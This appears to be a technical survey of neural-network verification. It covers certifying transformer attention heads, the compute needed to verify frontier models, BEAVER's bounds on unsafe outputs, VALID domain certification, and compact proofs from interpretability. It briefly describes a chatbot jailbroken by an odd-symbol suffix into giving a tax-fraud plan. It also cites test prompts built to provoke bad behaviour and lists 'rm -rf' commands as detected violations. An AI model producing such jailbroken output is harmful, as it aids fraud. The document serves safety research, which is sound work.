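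In one test, they tried to certify two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier research had identified as detecting repeated words. Over 60 sentences, they certified one head in every sentence at a radius of 0.0005 and in 95% at 0.001. They certified the other in 1.7% at 0.0005, and neither head at 0.002. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 2,700 seconds per sample. Attacks found no violation in 90.9% of cases, so the property could hold in more than twice as many cases as they certified.

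These radii, 0.001 to 0.002, cover only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so no certified set contains a sentence with even one word changed. For BERT-tiny, a two-layer language model, Zhang and colleagues also certified regions spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence. In the first layer, one head kept the same most-attended token in 43 to 57% of cases, and the other did so in 0 to 57%.

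Beyond the first layer, these certificates rely on sampling, so they are not proofs in the usual sense. The method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation, estimates the error from samples, and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 checks, but sampling can miss the worst input. They also derive an error bound that needs no sampling. On a small test transformer, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of that bound, so a strict proof using that bound would have to allow for an error at least 75 times as large.

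### What predicts the cost better

For networks with very few inputs, the size of the input set is probably the best single guide to verification difficulty. Another competition benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, and only two inputs. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT all solved its 32 instances. For larger inputs, the VGG-16 running times suggest that it matters how many values can vary and by how much.

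The number of unstable neurons depends on the input set, so it can differ between instances on the same network. A verifier can count them after one pass of computing bounds, before it starts a search.

Depth matters because each layer starts from the bounds of the one before. If looseness in the bounds doubled the width of the ranges at each layer, they would be 4,096 times too wide after 12 layers. Products make this worse, since doubling the width of both factors quadruples the gap. According to Zhang and colleagues, the usual layer-by-layer use of polynomials becomes infeasible after one layer of a pretrained transformer because the number of terms grows too fast.

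The kind of nonlinearity determines how much a smaller range helps. The table gives the distance between the best linear upper bound and the true value near the middle of a range of width w:

| Operation | Gap | Effect of halving the range |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, batch normalization | 0 | none needed |
| ReLU, range centered on 0 | w/4 | a split at 0 removes the gap |
| Product of two quantities, both of width w | w²/4 | a quarter of the gap remains |
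| Exponential, as in softmax | about w²/8 times its value | about a quarter remains |
| Sign, range containing 0 | up to 2 | no change while 0 is in the range |

A product has a smaller gap than an unstable ReLU when w is below 1, an equal gap at w = 1, and a larger gap above that. Attention can therefore be easy to bound when the perturbation is tiny.

Parameter count still determines much of the computation needed for one set of bounds. α,β-CROWN took nine seconds on even the easiest VGG-16 instances, compared with less than two on many transformer instances.

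## Language models: bounding the whole network or the answers to one prompt

Verifiers have so far handled either very small transformers or single attention heads of larger ones. To verify a complete language model, a verifier can either push bounds through all its layers, as for an image classifier, or, without analyzing the layers, bound the probability that the model's answer to a given prompt breaks a rule.

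### Splitting a network between two accelerators

Developers train large models on many accelerators (graphics processors and similar chips) because training them takes more memory than one chip has, but verifiers usually run on a single accelerator. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two training techniques to the verifier α,β-CROWN and tests them on two accelerators with 48 GB each.

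Both techniques target the memory used by weights and coefficients. When a verifier computes linear bounds backward through the layers, it keeps a matrix of coefficients with one row for each neuron it is bounding and one column for each neuron in the layer it has reached. This matrix can be as large as a weight matrix, or much larger.

Tensor parallelism across two accelerators gives each one half of the weights and half of the coefficients. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried it on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which has about 1.07 billion weights. Peak memory fell from 26.8 GB on one accelerator to 13.5 GB on each of two. This was by far the largest network in their tests, but it has only one hidden layer and one output, and it also fit on one accelerator.

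In deeper networks, tight bounds for the hidden neurons would require the accelerators to exchange data at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic for these neurons instead. On digit classifiers from the competition with 256 neurons per layer, this made no difference to the bounds at two layers, but loosened them by 4 to 6 at four layers and by 750 to 790 at six. The bounds were still sound, but bounds that loose are useless for a classifier whose scores differ by a few units.

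The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the stored weights across accelerators. The accelerators assemble each weight matrix just before they need it and discard it afterward. The calculations are the same as on one accelerator, so the bounds are bit-for-bit identical. On networks with 4,096 or 8,192 neurons per layer, peak memory fell by 34 to 39%.

Neither result carries over to the search through cases. During this search, α,β-CROWN stores separate slopes for each of the thousands of cases in a batch. The slopes took about 1.5 GB for a six-layer digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, and more than 4 GB for a CIFAR-100 classifier with 95 MB of weights. Splitting the weights of these two networks saved no memory, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin name splitting the slopes as the next step. They report no running times, but there is little reason to expect a speedup, because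 each accelerator still does all the arithmetic when the weights are split.

### What one set of bounds would cost at frontier scale

None of these networks was a language model, so we have to estimate how much computation verifying a frontier model would take. The estimate starts with an ordinary network of L layers with n neurons each. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes about L·n² multiplications, one per weight.

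*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the full backward calculation, and the number of steps it takes follows from that description. To bound the neurons of one layer, the verifier multiplies an n × n coefficient matrix by the weights of each earlier layer in turn. Each multiplication takes n³ steps, and a layer has L/2 earlier layers on average, so the total over all L layers is L²·n³/2. Lower and upper bounds need separate matrices, which doubles the total to L²·n³.

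Dividing by the compute for a forward pass leaves L·n, the total number of neurons. This is because every neuron requires its own row, and carrying one row back through the network takes about as much compute as running the network once.

For a large language model, assume the following:

- The model has 100 layers of width 10,000. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × width² weights, so the model has 120 billion.
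- The prompt has 1,000 tokens, and all their vectors may vary. Each layer then has 10 million values to bound. (This ignores values inside attention and the wider feed-forward layers, which would raise the cost several times.)
- A forward pass takes two operations per weight and token, or 2.4 × 10^14 in total.
- An accelerator performs 10^15 operations per second and never waits for data.

The network has 100 × 10 million values, so computing full backward bounds requires a billion forward passes, or 2.4 × 10^23 operations. This would take one accelerator 7.6 years.

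That is a lot of computation, but it is feasible. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest training run it knows of used about 5 × 10^26 operations, about 2,000 times as many. The largest known AI data center has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If each chip reached the assumed speed, the data center would finish the calculation in under three minutes.

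Memory is a bigger obstacle. A full coefficient matrix between two layers has 10 million rows and 10 million columns, or 10^14 entries. At four bytes each, the entries take up 400 terabytes, more than 800 times the size of the model's weights. Tensor parallelism would have to spread the matrix over more than 8,000 accelerators like those of Vorobyov and Ilyushin.

Batching avoids this, because the rows do not depend on each other. A verifier can process 1,000 rows at a time in 40 GB, but it then needs 10,000 batches per layer, and the total arithmetic stays the same.

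All of this computation produces a single set of bounds. A search that splits 20 times along every branch has about a million cases, and at nearly three minutes each, they would occupy the whole data center for five years. Verifiers can reuse the first set of hidden bounds in every case, which takes much less computation but gives looser results.

The estimate also depends heavily on how many tokens may vary. In most language models, a token's vectors depend only on that token and earlier ones, so if only the last token varies, the vectors for all the others stay fixed. Each layer then has 10,000 values to bound instead of 10 million, and each row passes through only one token's share of the network. Together, these reduce the computation by a factor of a million, to about four minutes on one accelerator.

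### Cheaper bounds and why they loosen

Several methods avoid the backward calculation for every hidden neuron. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) compares their costs. Intervals cost about as much as two forward passes. Linear bounds carried forward from the input cost about one pass per input value for each of the two bounds. A verifier can also use intervals for the hidden neurons and calculate backward only once, from the output. Under the assumptions above, this gives:

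| Method | Forward passes | Time on one accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 2 | 0.5 seconds |
| Intervals, then one backward calculation | 3 | 0.7 seconds |
| Linear bounds carried forward | 20 million | 8 weeks |
| Full backward linear bounds | 1 billion | 7.6 years |

Other methods compromise by doing only part of the backward calculation. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) goes back only a few layers from each neuron, then substitutes formulas already calculated for the layer it has reached. In a 100-layer network, going back one layer instead of an average of 50 reduces the computation by a factor of about 50. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a tool that skips the backward calculation wherever intervals are already exact.

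The fast methods take less than a second, but their bounds get looser with every layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer that takes two inputs between −1 and 1 and outputs their sum and their difference, which both lie between −2 and 2. If the same layer is applied again, its first output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it ignores that the sum and the difference depend on the same inputs, which is known as the dependency problem.

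Each additional pair of layers doubles the error, so after 100 layers the intervals are about 10^15 times too wide, even though this network has no ReLUs and only adds and subtracts. The error grows at different rates in real networks, and certified training can slow it down. But nobody has trained a frontier model that way, and certified training made image classifiers much less accurate. An interval calculation on a frontier model would probably finish in a second and produce bounds too wide to prove anything.

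### Verified networks grow more slowly than frontier models

VGG-16, the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026, was already a benchmark in 2022, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), but the properties to be verified now allow more of its inputs to vary. The 2022 properties allowed between one and about 95,000 inputs to vary, partly because the software that read the specification files could not handle more. The 2026 properties allow up to all 150,528.

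Over the same period, Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models grew about fivefold per year, or about 625-fold in four years. Its uncertainty range is four- to sixfold per year, or 256-fold to about 1,300-fold in four years.

However, training computation is a poor measure of model size, because developers also train on more data. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* noted that the best open models of the time had fewer parameters than GPT-3, a 2020 model, but were much better. Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reports an estimate by the market researcher Omdia that frontier models' parameter counts grew by only about 5% per year from 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the previous two years. Such estimates are uncertain because leading companies rarely publish parameter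 counts.

If Omdia is right, the gap in size has hardly widened since 2022, but it was already very large. Llama 3.3, one of the open models Epoch AI mentions, has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGG-16.

Cheaper hardware will close this gap slowly at best. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% per year since 2023, so it doubles every 1.7 years. At that rate, it would take 52 years for a billion forward passes to cost what one costs now. In a search where each split doubles the number of cases, a fixed budget would cover one more level of splits every 1.7 years.

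Verification takes more computation when a company keeps its weights secret, because outsiders cannot run a verifier on them. Zhong and colleagues' system, PANDA, lets the company prove that a set of linear bounds is correct without revealing the weights. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing others that a statement is true without revealing why. For networks with up to 2.9 million parameters, producing a proof took five minutes and checking it took ten seconds. Earlier work on a related fairness property could handle only networks with about 100 parameters. PANDA covers a single calculation of bounds, but no search.

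### BEAVER: a tree of possible answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound the probability that the answer to one prompt satisfies a constraint.

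Their verifier, BEAVER, builds a tree that starts with the empty answer. It repeats the following steps:

1. It picks the unresolved entry with the highest probability.
2. If this is an unfinished answer, BEAVER runs the model once and adds every possible next token, including the token that ends the answer.
3. If it is a finished answer, BEAVER runs a checking program on it and records whether it satisfies the constraint.

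The lower bound is the total probability of the finished answers that satisfied the constraint. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that violated it. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of everything unresolved, which could still satisfy or violate the constraint.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that writes computer commands. The prompt asks for a list of files, and an answer violates the constraint if it contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or the name of the password file. BEAVER stops once every unresolved entry has a probability of at most 0.08, the tolerance.

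| Step | Answer so far | Probability | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | adds `ls` 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12, others 0.13 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | `ls` | 0.60 | adds `-la` 0.36, end 0.18, `-R` 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la` | 0.36 | adds end 0.30, other 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | `ls -la`, finished | 0.30 | satisfies | 0.30 | 1 |
| 5 | `ls`, finished | 0.18 | satisfies | 0.48 | 1 |
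| 6 | `echo` | 0.15 | adds `~` 0.10, end 0.05 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 7 | `rm` | 0.12 | adds `-rf` 0.10, end 0.02 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 8 | `echo ~` | 0.10 | adds end 0.10 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 9 | `rm -rf` | 0.10 | adds `/home` 0.09, end 0.01 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 10 | `echo ~`, finished | 0.10 | satisfies | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11 | `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | adds end 0.09 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 12 | `rm -rf /home`, finished | 0.09 | violates | 0.58 | 0.91 |

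After eight runs of the model, the probability of an acceptable answer lies between 0.58 and 0.91. In this example BEAVER could also stop early on bad branches, because no later token can undo an `rm`. Counting `rm` and `chmod` as violations as soon as they appear would save three runs and lower the upper bound to 0.83.

Expanding the most likely unfinished answer first is the best possible order. An answer's probability cannot rise as it gets longer, so every beginning of an answer is at least as likely as the whole. Any verifier of this kind has to expand every unfinished answer whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. With a tolerance of 0.001, at most 1,000 beginnings of any given length can exceed it, so covering answers of up to 32 tokens takes at most 32,000 runs of the model. By comparison, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10^166 different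 32-token answers.

The number of runs depends on how the model spreads its probability over answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree and notes that the tree's size does not depend on the model's parameters. A larger model needs more computation for each run, but no quantity like L·n multiplies the total.

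### Five models and three constraints

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the three tasks had 300 prompts, which combined a request with instructions meant to provoke bad behavior:

- Privacy: the answer, of up to 16 tokens, must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the leaked Enron archive.
- Secure code: a completion of up to 32 tokens in C or C++ must not match a rule in a detector of insecure code.
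- Toxicity: no part of a continuation of up to 32 tokens may get a score of 0.5 or more from Detoxify, a neural network that rates toxic language.

A prompt counted as risky if its upper bound was below 0.9, and as safe if its lower bound was at least 0.9. All other prompts counted as open. "Safe" is a generous label, since it allows up to one answer in ten to violate the constraint. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts, and the average bounds for toxicity.

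| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity | Average toxicity bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 0.68–0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 0.03–0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 0.00–0.39 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 0.57–0.79 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 0.02–0.24 |

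Each prompt took an average of 3.5 seconds for privacy, 133 for secure code and 123 for toxicity, with 32 prompts running at once. The 300 prompts in each task took less than 25 minutes in total on one H100, or on two for the largest model. On toxicity, the 70-billion-parameter model needed slightly fewer runs per prompt than the 4-billion-parameter model (511 against 560). Running Detoxify took up most of the time on that task.

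Bounds for the short privacy answers were tight, with an average gap of at most 0.043. The other gaps were much wider, and closing them takes a lot of computation. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrowed the average gap from 0.39 to 0.15 and reduced the open prompts from 176 to 99. It also raised the average number of runs from about 220 to 6,100.

An alternative is to sample answers at random and check them, but this wastes effort because it keeps drawing the same likely answers. Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier that had the same budget and added up the probabilities of the distinct answers it drew. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the runs. On secure code, its advantage was only 1.2-fold.

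BEAVER accepts any constraint that a deterministic program can check from the finished answer alone. The program can be a text search, a code analyzer or another neural network, including a language model if it always gives the same verdict on the same text. This makes specifications easy to write, but the checker's mistakes carry over into the guarantee. For example, if Detoxify fails to flag an insult, BEAVER counts that answer as acceptable.

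The guarantee also covers only the exact probabilities that the model returned. These vary slightly between runs because of how the serving software does its arithmetic, and repeating the same experiment changed the verdict on three to six of 300 prompts. The sampling settings matter even more, and a proof for one setting does not apply to another. If the software always picks the most likely token, for example, there is only one possible answer, and no prompt is left undecided.

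### Long answers

Answers of 16 or 32 tokens are very short, and the method gets much weaker on longer ones. Suppose the most likely token always has probability 0.9. The probability of the most likely answer then falls below a tolerance of 0.001 after 66 tokens. BEAVER would never finish a longer answer, so the lower bound would stay at 0 unless the model might also stop early. To finish an answer of 1,000 tokens, BEAVER would need a tolerance of about 10^−46.

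A one-sided bound takes less work, since a verifier can prove that a prompt is risky from a few bad answers. Nazeri and colleagues compute a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates harmful from harmless answers, and use it to steer the search toward harmful ones. The bound is sound even if the direction is wrong, because they add up only the true probabilities of the harmful answers they find. Their method can never prove a prompt safe. When Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented it and gave it the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, it identified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER did. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, for example, it identified 20 and BEAVER identified 47.

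For long answers, a statistical guarantee is more realistic. If 10,000 independently sampled answers to a prompt are all harmless, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard formula for estimating proportions, gives 99% confidence that the probability of a harmful answer is below 0.053%. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the answers, but showing that the probability is below one in a billion would take about five billion samples.

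Wadhwa and colleagues combined the two approaches for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before a short answer. They sampled the chains and ran BEAVER only on the answers. In the tests on secure code, 22% of one model's chains with acceptable draft code led to a risky answer, as did 49% of another's. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line and the answer added it, so a risky answer did not necessarily contradict the draft.

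### From one prompt to every prompt

A guarantee for one prompt does not extend to other prompts. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a health chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud but gives a five-point plan once the user adds a string of odd symbols. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, too many to verify one by one.

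Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts per task at random from larger sets, so they could estimate the share of risky prompts in each set. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky for each model, and at least 89% of the toxicity prompts are risky for Llama-3.3-70B. These sets contain only 4,096 to 10,000 prompts, so at its reported speed BEAVER could check every prompt in any one of them in about six hours or less. Prompts that an attacker writes outside these sets are a harder problem.

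VALID, the method of Emde and colleagues, does cover every possible prompt. It changes the system instead of analyzing the model. Developers train a small "guide" model only on texts from the permitted subject, and the guide never sees the prompt. The large model proposes an answer y to a prompt x. VALID accepts it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

where L(y | x) is the probability that the large model gives to the answer, G(y) is the guide's probability, N is the number of tokens and k is a chosen threshold. If VALID rejects the answer, the large model tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines to answer.

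In each attempt, the system outputs y with probability L(y | x) if y passes the test and 0 otherwise, so this probability is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Over T attempts, the total probability is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound does not depend on the prompt, so it holds for every prompt.

For answers of 10 tokens, with k = 5 and T = 1, the bound is 2^50 × 10^−30, or about 10^−15, if the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 0.001. If the guide gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 0.05, the bound is above 1 and therefore restricts nothing.

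Emde and colleagues applied this to Llama-3-8B as a medical assistant, with a guide of 184 million parameters. They set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers. The bound was then below 10^−10 for 95% of the off-topic answers in their test set. The model's score on a set of medical questions fell from 73.4% without a guarantee to 66.7% with a limit of 10^−5 for every off-topic test answer, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10^−10.

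Each bound applies to only one specific answer, which limits the guarantee. There are so many ways to explain tax fraud that their total probability could be large even if each has a probability below 10^−15. Emde and colleagues note that adding up the bounds over all forbidden answers is infeasible, so they check the limit only on a finite test set. The guide also doesn't measure whether an answer fits the question, because it processes only the answer. It scores "Once a year" the same whether the question is about tax returns, where the answer is good, or about showering, where it is bad.

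VALID suits an assistant with a narrow subject, since a general-purpose model has no such subject to train a guide on. The guide also probably cannot tell a sentence from its opposite. The guarantee covers only the combined system, so it no longer holds if someone obtains the large model's weights and runs it without the filter.

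## A toy transformer: shorter proofs from knowing how the network works

Someone who knows how a particular network gets its answers may be able to write a shorter proof about it. BEAVER and VALID don't use information about what happens inside a language model, and bound propagation treats every network alike, whatever it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried using such knowledge on a small transformer in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability means reverse-engineering a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow.

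The transformer takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head, no ReLU layer and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which on average gave the right answer on 99.92% of all inputs.

Gross and colleagues' specification covers every possible input, unlike local robustness, but it only requires a minimum accuracy over all of them. Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem, proved by hand, that a program never returns a number above the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. The second is the record of running that program on one network. Nearly all of the proof's length is in the second part, so they measure length by the number of arithmetic operations.

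The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. If each input had 20 numbers instead of four, the proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

### What the attention head does

The network gives its answer at the last position, where the head takes a weighted average over the four numbers. Attention scores rise by about 1.24 per unit, so after softmax each number gets about e^1.24, or 3.5, times the weight of a number one unit smaller. The head then copies the number it attended to by raising that number's output score. For the input (3, 58, 60, 12), 60 gets about 92% of the attention and 58 gets almost all the rest.

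The order of the numbers also has a small effect, and so does a direct path from the last number to the output. A proof has to account for both, but it can assume the worst case for each without weakening its guarantee much.

### Three shorter proofs

The first shortcut groups the inputs. To cover (3, 58, 60, 12), the proof only needs to check simpler inputs that contain 60, end in 12, and fill the other places with copies of 60 and one other number, either 3 or 58. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 3 and 58 cannot cause a larger error than the worse of the two would alone, and the network is right on the original input if it is right on all the simpler ones.

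There are only about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a last and a third number. The program assumes the worst about their order, and it calculates the contribution of each part of the network once and stores it. This takes 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer than running every input, and proves an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary. Adding more numbers to the input requires little extra computation. With 20 numbers, the proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4%, compared with an estimated true accuracy of 99.5%.

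The second shortcut avoids going through every third number. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, copying the largest number typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead. A smaller number could add about 43 points to a wrong answer if it got as much attention as the largest. A number one step below the largest gets 3.4 times less attention, so it could still add 13 points, enough to overturn a 7-point lead. A number three steps below could add only about 1 point.

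So the program sets a gap for each case and considers only the worst number beyond it. It counts an input as a failure if another number falls inside the gap, which happens for about 6.9% of all inputs in that network. Finding good gaps can take longer than running the network on every input, but the proof only needs to list and check the gaps. The proof takes 2^21 operations and shows that the network is correct on at least 70.2% of inputs.

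The dependency problem also arises when the program adds up the worst cases for two parts of the network that depend on the same number. Moving the average of one part into the other before taking minimums removes most of the error. Without this step, the proof gives only 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

The third shortcut works because attention scores hardly depend on the last number. The program can replace the 64 × 64 table of scores with essentially one list of 64 scores, plus a bound on the error. The fit is very good because the strongest component of the table is about 620 times as strong as the next.

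| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Group inputs (cubic) | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use gaps | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention table | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Same, without multiplying out the errors | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The computation for the proofs in the last two rows would grow more slowly with network size, but at this size they save none. Most of the savings come from the first shortcut, which requires the least understanding of what the network learned.

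### Small errors that add up

The last row is so weak because of small errors. The attention table is the product of four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the strongest components of each, the remainders looked like random noise. Multiplied together, these remainders change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, and on the same scale one step from a number to the next is worth about 7. The noise is therefore harmless, but the program can only find this out by multiplying the matrices, which is the work a shorter proof tries to avoid. Otherwise it has to assume that the errors combine in the worst way:

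| How the program bounds the error | Bound | In steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Bound row differences, with partial products | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 | 6 |
| Bound row differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four | 2,732 | 390 |

Singular values and Frobenius norms are two standard measures of the size of a matrix. An error of 14 steps could make the network attend to 46 when the largest number is 60, so a proof with that bound can't show that the network is correct on most inputs.

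Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and see them as a key obstacle for larger networks. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't add up. They mention, as one option, estimating the typical effect of noise here instead of proving a worst-case bound.

Gross and colleagues could not shorten the proof that the head copies correctly. The network represents 64 different numbers by vectors with only 32 entries, yet the correct number gets the highest score for all but the few smallest numbers. The researchers don't know how the matrices produce this result, so all their proofs multiply the matrices out in full.

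### Networks with ReLU layers

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a transformer with 512 ReLU neurons that adds two numbers modulo 59, meaning it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 59. Earlier researchers had explained every part of such networks except the ReLU layer. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one rectangle in an approximation to the area under a curve. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the total area is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)) for some frequency k, which is largest when c is the right answer.

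The curve is never steeper than 2, so a rectangle's error depends only on its width and position. One sum over the neurons therefore bounds the error for every input. For the four frequencies in the paper's main network, the sum bounded the relative error at 48 to 70%, while the true error was 3 to 5%. The bound is loose because it adds up the rectangles' errors, many of which actually cancel. It also covers only the ReLU layer's error, not the accuracy of the whole network.

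Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proved accuracy for 100 networks with one hidden layer. Each network takes two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and outputs the result of doing one after the other. From their explanation of the weights, Wu and colleagues build an idealized network so symmetrical that running it once gives the correct answer's lead over the others for all 14,400 inputs. Their program then bounds how far the real network can deviate from the idealized one, and counts an input as proved if the lead is larger than this bound.

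This took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. All the networks were about 100% accurate. The method proved accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, but for about half it proved only a lower bound close to 0%. Wu and colleagues looked into the failures and found that many of those networks did not match the explanation of how they worked.

### Proving what an edit removes

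Developers sometimes try to remove a harmful skill from a network by switching off the part that seems to produce it. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) proved for small networks that such an edit removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a region. The skills they studied, such as detecting whether a sequence contains more « than », have exact definitions.

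| Network | Size | Method | Radius: removed | Radius: preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 2 inputs, 16 neurons | exact | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 |
| Simplified transformer | width 8, 2 heads, 1 layer | exact | 0.0156 | 0.0125 |
| Standard transformer | width 64, 4 heads, 2 layers | linear bounds | 0.0091 | 0.0079 |

With six tokens and one head, the exact method took 230 seconds to check the unedited model at width 8 and did not finish within 300 seconds at width 12. For the standard transformer, replacing even one token moves the input about 324 times the certified radius, so the proof does not cover any change of wording.

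Uddin and colleagues also show why testing cannot replace the proof. Three ReLUs can form a bump narrow enough to fit between any finite set of test points, and the skill remains inside that bump. Ordinary training can produce the same failure. In three of 160 trained networks with four or five inputs, the edit passed every test, but the solver found an input where the skill was still there.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks explanations instead of edits. It uses solvers to check whether a small part of a transformer, called a circuit, makes the same decisions as a simple reference program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both compact proofs and methods for finding circuits with guarantees still work only on small models.

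### Does training make networks easy to verify?

One could argue that trained networks avoid the worst case, unlike networks built from 3-SAT formulas, because they generalize, which suggests they have learned something simpler than a table of answers. A proof that uses this simpler structure could then be short.

For a transformer that picks the largest of 20 numbers, knowing how the network works reduced the computation needed for a proof from 2^148 operations to 2^29. The same proof worked for all 151 copies of the network. Among proofs of the same length, those for networks that fit the explanation better tended to guarantee higher accuracy.

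But the structure didn't account for the whole network, and a proof has to cover the rest too. The cubic proof leaves almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unproved, although the network gets only about 13,000 wrong. That might be acceptable for estimating accuracy, but it is far from enough for a safety property that must never fail, because the failures could be anywhere among the unproved inputs.

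A second problem for the argument is that the networks of Wu and colleagues all learned the same very regular function, yet the proof still failed for about half of them. ReluSplitter showed something similar by rewriting networks without changing what they compute. A network can compute a simple function with complicated weights, and ordinary training doesn't favor weights that are easy to reason about. These tasks were also unusually favorable, since each has a known mathematical solution that researchers could look for in the weights.

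With language models, researchers have no such solution to look for. They often interpret these models through a replacement network, a simpler network trained to imitate one layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded how far these replacements can deviate from GPT-2 when someone rephrases a sentence. The bounds grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger actual deviations there, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining one replacement reduced its bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. Ladner and Althoff checked each layer separately because verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model.

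So trained networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case, but only to the extent that someone understands how they work. These experiments don't show that every true property of a trained network has a short proof.

### Who does the analysis

These papers count computer operations but not human work, most of which is done once for each task and type of network. Gross and colleagues interpreted one network in detail. Their 102 proof strategies then ran without a new analysis on the other 150 networks, and on 604 more that pick the largest of five, ten or 20 numbers. A new task requires a new explanation. Two research groups had already published explanations of the networks that Wu and colleagues studied, but when Wu and colleagues turned one explanation into a proof, it guaranteed an accuracy of only 0% for every network.

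Full understanding is hard even for much smaller networks. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, released a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases in *AlgZoo*. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, according to 4o4 AI's summary of the release, also titled *AlgZoo*.

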